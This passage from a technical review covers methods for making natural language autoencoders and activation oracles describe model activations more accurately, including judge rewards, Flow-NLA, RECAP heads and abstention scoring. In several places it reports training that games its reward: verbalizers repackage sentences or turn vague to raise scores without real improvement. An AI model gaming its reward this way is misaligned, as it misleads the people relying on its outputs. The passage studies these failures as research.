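The evidence is thin because it comes from one unreviewed experiment on one model, with no comparison run that trained for the same 800 steps without the check. The main measure of success is also the quantity that training rewarded. Unlike the F1 score in AVPO, g has no penalty for omissions, so an NLA that names only the last word of the text could score 1. An exact search also penalizes some of the most valuable claims. For example, when Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions of that prompt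 mentioned "Russian", which would have failed the search if the word was not in the prompt.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a more flexible check, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Opus reads the source text up to the chosen token, four sampled continuations, and the group of descriptions that the NLA wrote for one activation. It gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and training adds

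0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. The researchers chose the multiplier so that the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in reward. The continuations allow Opus to check claims about what comes next. Claims about the model's inner state neither earn nor lose points, which avoids punishing them but gives the NLA no reason to spend its limited words on them.

The researchers first applied this reward throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. One source text was an announcement by a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards. The standard NLA placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge's reward described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

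That vague description isn't necessarily worse, because if the activation didn't contain the university's name, the verbalizer could only have guessed it. But an NLA that becomes vague about everything will also omit specifics it could have got right, and measuring vagueness doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The researchers therefore applied the judge's reward only at the end, for 50 steps after the usual 500. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims, while vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on their scale. Performance got clearly worse only at reporting concepts the researchers had added to the model's activations.

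Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on has worked less well. Dingeto tried both selecting the best samples for further training and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Both methods raised the reward, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

### Rebuilding a noisy activation

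*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes a different approach, Flow-NLA, which keeps the source text out of the reward and changes the reconstructor's task. It is meant to reward partial information, such as narrowing four equally likely compass directions to "east or west", for which the ordinary NLA reward gives nothing.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description together with a noisy copy of the activation:

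x_noisy = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here x is the standardised activation and ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to identify which part of the input is noise, and a good description helps by ruling out some possible activations.

In the paper's example, the true activation points east, at (1, 0), and b/a is 0.6. After dividing by a, the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), about as close to north as to east. Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "east or west" rules out north and moves the estimate to about (0.91, 0), which reduces the squared error to less than 0.01. The description now earns a reward even though the directions it allows still average to zero.

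The full reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

The reconstructor's estimate of the noise is ε̂, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, where the input is almost all noise, to 8, where it is almost clean. A description makes little difference at either end, because an almost clean input already reveals the activation, and with almost pure noise only the average matters, as in an ordinary NLA. About 96% of the variation used to rank competing descriptions came from λ between −4 and 4.

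The table compares finished NLAs trained with the standard reward to those trained with Flow-NLA. The last column gives a score for how well a judge can predict from the description whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of the text they occupy | Writing defects per description | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
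| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 54.7% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 44.2% → 33.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 41.5% → 38.9% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

Invention fell for all three models, but most claims still lacked support. The runs also differed in more than the reward, which weakens the comparison. Flow-NLA is harder to train because its reconstructor has to learn a whole distribution of activations, and that distribution changes whenever the verbalizer does. The researchers therefore scored descriptions with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's weights. They abandoned an earlier reward based on generated activations because the generated activations became too similar to one another, even while the average reconstruction improved.

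### More activations to read

A verbalizer may invent fewer details if it is given more activations. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracle's hallucinations decreased roughly linearly as they supplied activations from more token positions.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the NLA a summary of earlier positions. A small attention layer compares the current activation with all those before it, gives the best matches the most weight, and combines them into one extra input vector. Compared with an NLA that reads several layers at one token, this version did better at revealing when a book was written and about equally well on the other tests.

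The researchers' "improved NLA" uses multiple layers, the summary of earlier positions and the 50 training steps with the accuracy judge. It beat the standard recipe on most of their tests, but was no better at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because the activations contain little information about either.

They also tested a change aimed at cost, since describing every token of a long transcript takes too much computing. An NLA can instead read the average of w neighbouring activations, each scaled to length one:

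h̄ = (1/w) Σ h_i / ‖h_i‖

With a window of 64 tokens (w = 64), something present at only one token contributes 1/64 of the sum, while something present at every token keeps its full share. Secret words, which appear mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, therefore became harder to find as the window grew, but signs that the model had fabricated information became easier to find until the window extended beyond the fabricated passage. Training the NLA partly on averages of 4 to 256 activations made wide windows more useful for finding secret words and added concepts. The researchers left this change out of their improved NLA.

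### Questions that an oracle can answer

The LatentQA questions reward activation oracles for guessing, so Bauer and colleagues propose replacing them with questions that can be answered from the activations but are hard to answer from the surrounding text.

They build such questions from the target model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. It tries to write one that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from that part's activations. For instance, if a model is about to abandon a method, its activations may reflect this before the text does.

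Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the original oracle's AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Replacing only the web text in the nearby-word task with the target model's own reasoning raised the score to 0.274. The complete recipe, which also includes more layers and stronger injection, raised the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the improvements in hallucination and vagueness "modest but significant". Much of their training text was mathematics, which may limit how well the gains carry over to other subjects.

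Their attempts to add preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards mostly failed. DPO often made the oracle repeat a few stock answers. GRPO, with rewards for answers that were specific, correct and sensitive to the activation, improved some scores and worsened others. They attribute these results to the judge, which couldn't reliably tell good oracle answers from bad ones even with written criteria. AVPO's judge had an easier task because it could compare each answer with the source text.

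### Training to admit uncertainty

Better questions reduce the need to guess, but an oracle also needs a way to decline to answer when the activation doesn't contain the answer. Dingeto lists "calibrated abstention where content is absent" among the goals for verbalizers. "Calibrated" means the verbalizer's confidence matches how often it is right.

A simple scoring rule shows what the reward would have to do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I can't tell" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), so answering pays only if

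p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1 the oracle should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. With c = 0 it should always guess. AVPO's question-based rewards correspond to c = 0, since a wrong answer and a refusal both get zero reward.

Choosing c is easier than finding the right labels. The correct response depends on whether the activation contains the answer, but the source text can't show this and a probe can show it only sometimes. Agreement between repeated samples could also guide the labels. Bauer and colleagues already use it to filter an oracle's answers, and they suggest writing training questions about topics that recur in many NLA descriptions of the same activation. This would probably remove one-off inventions, but it would keep those that the NLA makes every time.

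The vague NLA descriptions suggest a risk with this approach. If the penalty for wrong claims is too large, a verbalizer can avoid it by making no specific claims, so training would also have to penalise leaving out answers that the activation contains.

### Training the target model to be readable

All of these methods leave the target model alone. Dingeto argues that this limits them, because a verbalizer can't reliably report facts that are missing from the activation or hard to extract. His method, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. It attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer during training and adds their loss to the usual loss for predicting text:

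L = L_text + w · L_heads

The heads learn to predict the chosen facts from the activation, and the target model learns to store those facts in a form the heads can use. The weight w sets how much predicting these facts counts relative to predicting text.

In the template stories about characters such as Mia, new probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, and newly trained verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time. The text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of information, and a rise of 0.01 nats makes the model about 1% less certain of the right token.)

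The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a readable record of whether each had occurred recently. New probes detected the words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP. Of a new verbalizer's claims that a word was in the text, 44% were true, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. More than half were still false, even though a probe could read the information. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

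With 64 words, the loss rose by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, a 13–18% drop in the probability of the right token. The 512-word run also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the number of words may not explain the whole increase.

RECAP can't be applied to a finished model without further training, and the chosen facts again become hard to read within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning unless the heads stay in use. The developer must also decide in advance which facts matter. Badly designed heads can hide a failure. In one run with 512 rare words, the heads got a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent.

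The probes can also check a verbalizer's claims directly. On Pythia-160M, a probe caught 93% of the false claims about the chosen words, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. For words that RECAP hadn't covered, the probe did no better than it did on the ordinary model.

### Better reading or better guessing

A verbalizer has no access to the source text when it writes, so any claim that fits one text better than another must draw on the activation. But many claims fit many texts, so a verbalizer can raise its accuracy by learning which names are common in medical notes, or by replacing a specific claim with one that is nearly always true.

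One way to separate these effects is to check each description against both its own text and a different text on the same topic. Suppose training raises the share of supported claims from 20% to 40% for its own text, and from 5% to 22% for the other text. The gap has grown only from 15 to 18 points, so most of the improvement could come from better guesses based on the topic alone.

Zhao and colleagues report no control of this kind for AVPO, and none is reported for the self-published experiment with exact matching. Fewer than 1% of AVPO's outputs were identical for different texts, so the model wasn't ignoring its input, but that is a very weak test. The gist scores may reflect better reading of the activations, better guessing or both.

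The late accuracy reward in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* has no direct control either, but two other results are relevant. The NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to activations. Since these concepts aren't in the text, a verbalizer that relied more on what usually appears in such texts would miss them. It may also have learned that mentioning anything out of place lowers its reward. Either habit would be a problem in an audit, where the out-of-place content is often what matters. However, its scores for hidden facts about authors and books didn't fall noticeably, so it hadn't stopped reading the activation in general.

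The objection applies least to Flow-NLA, whose reward never uses the source text. The researchers left the text out because using it could push descriptions away from what can be learned from the activation alone. On a test with pairs of nearly identical passages, Flow-NLA did about as well as the standard NLA on Apertus and slightly worse on Qwen and Gemma. Its lower rate of invention therefore seems to come from leaving out false claims, not from extracting more information from the activation.

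Bauer and colleagues address the problem in both their questions and their tests. Their oracle improved considerably on the test that uses identical words after different earlier text, which is hard to explain by better general guessing. Text inversion could still explain the improvement, and their early run with text in place of activations is too uncertain to tell whether it does.

Dingeto has the most direct control. The same verbalizer training on an ordinary Pythia model produced true claims only 6% of the time, so the rise to 44% must come from RECAP's changes to the activations. However, the chosen facts are words from the text, and altering the activation that held them barely affected what the model did next. RECAP makes stored information easier to read, but describing that information does not necessarily explain the model's behaviour.

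A similar control for the rewards based on the source text would be to train a second verbalizer with the activations shuffled among the texts. The second verbalizer could earn the reward only by guessing, so its accuracy would show how much of the first verbalizer's improvement doesn't depend on the activations.
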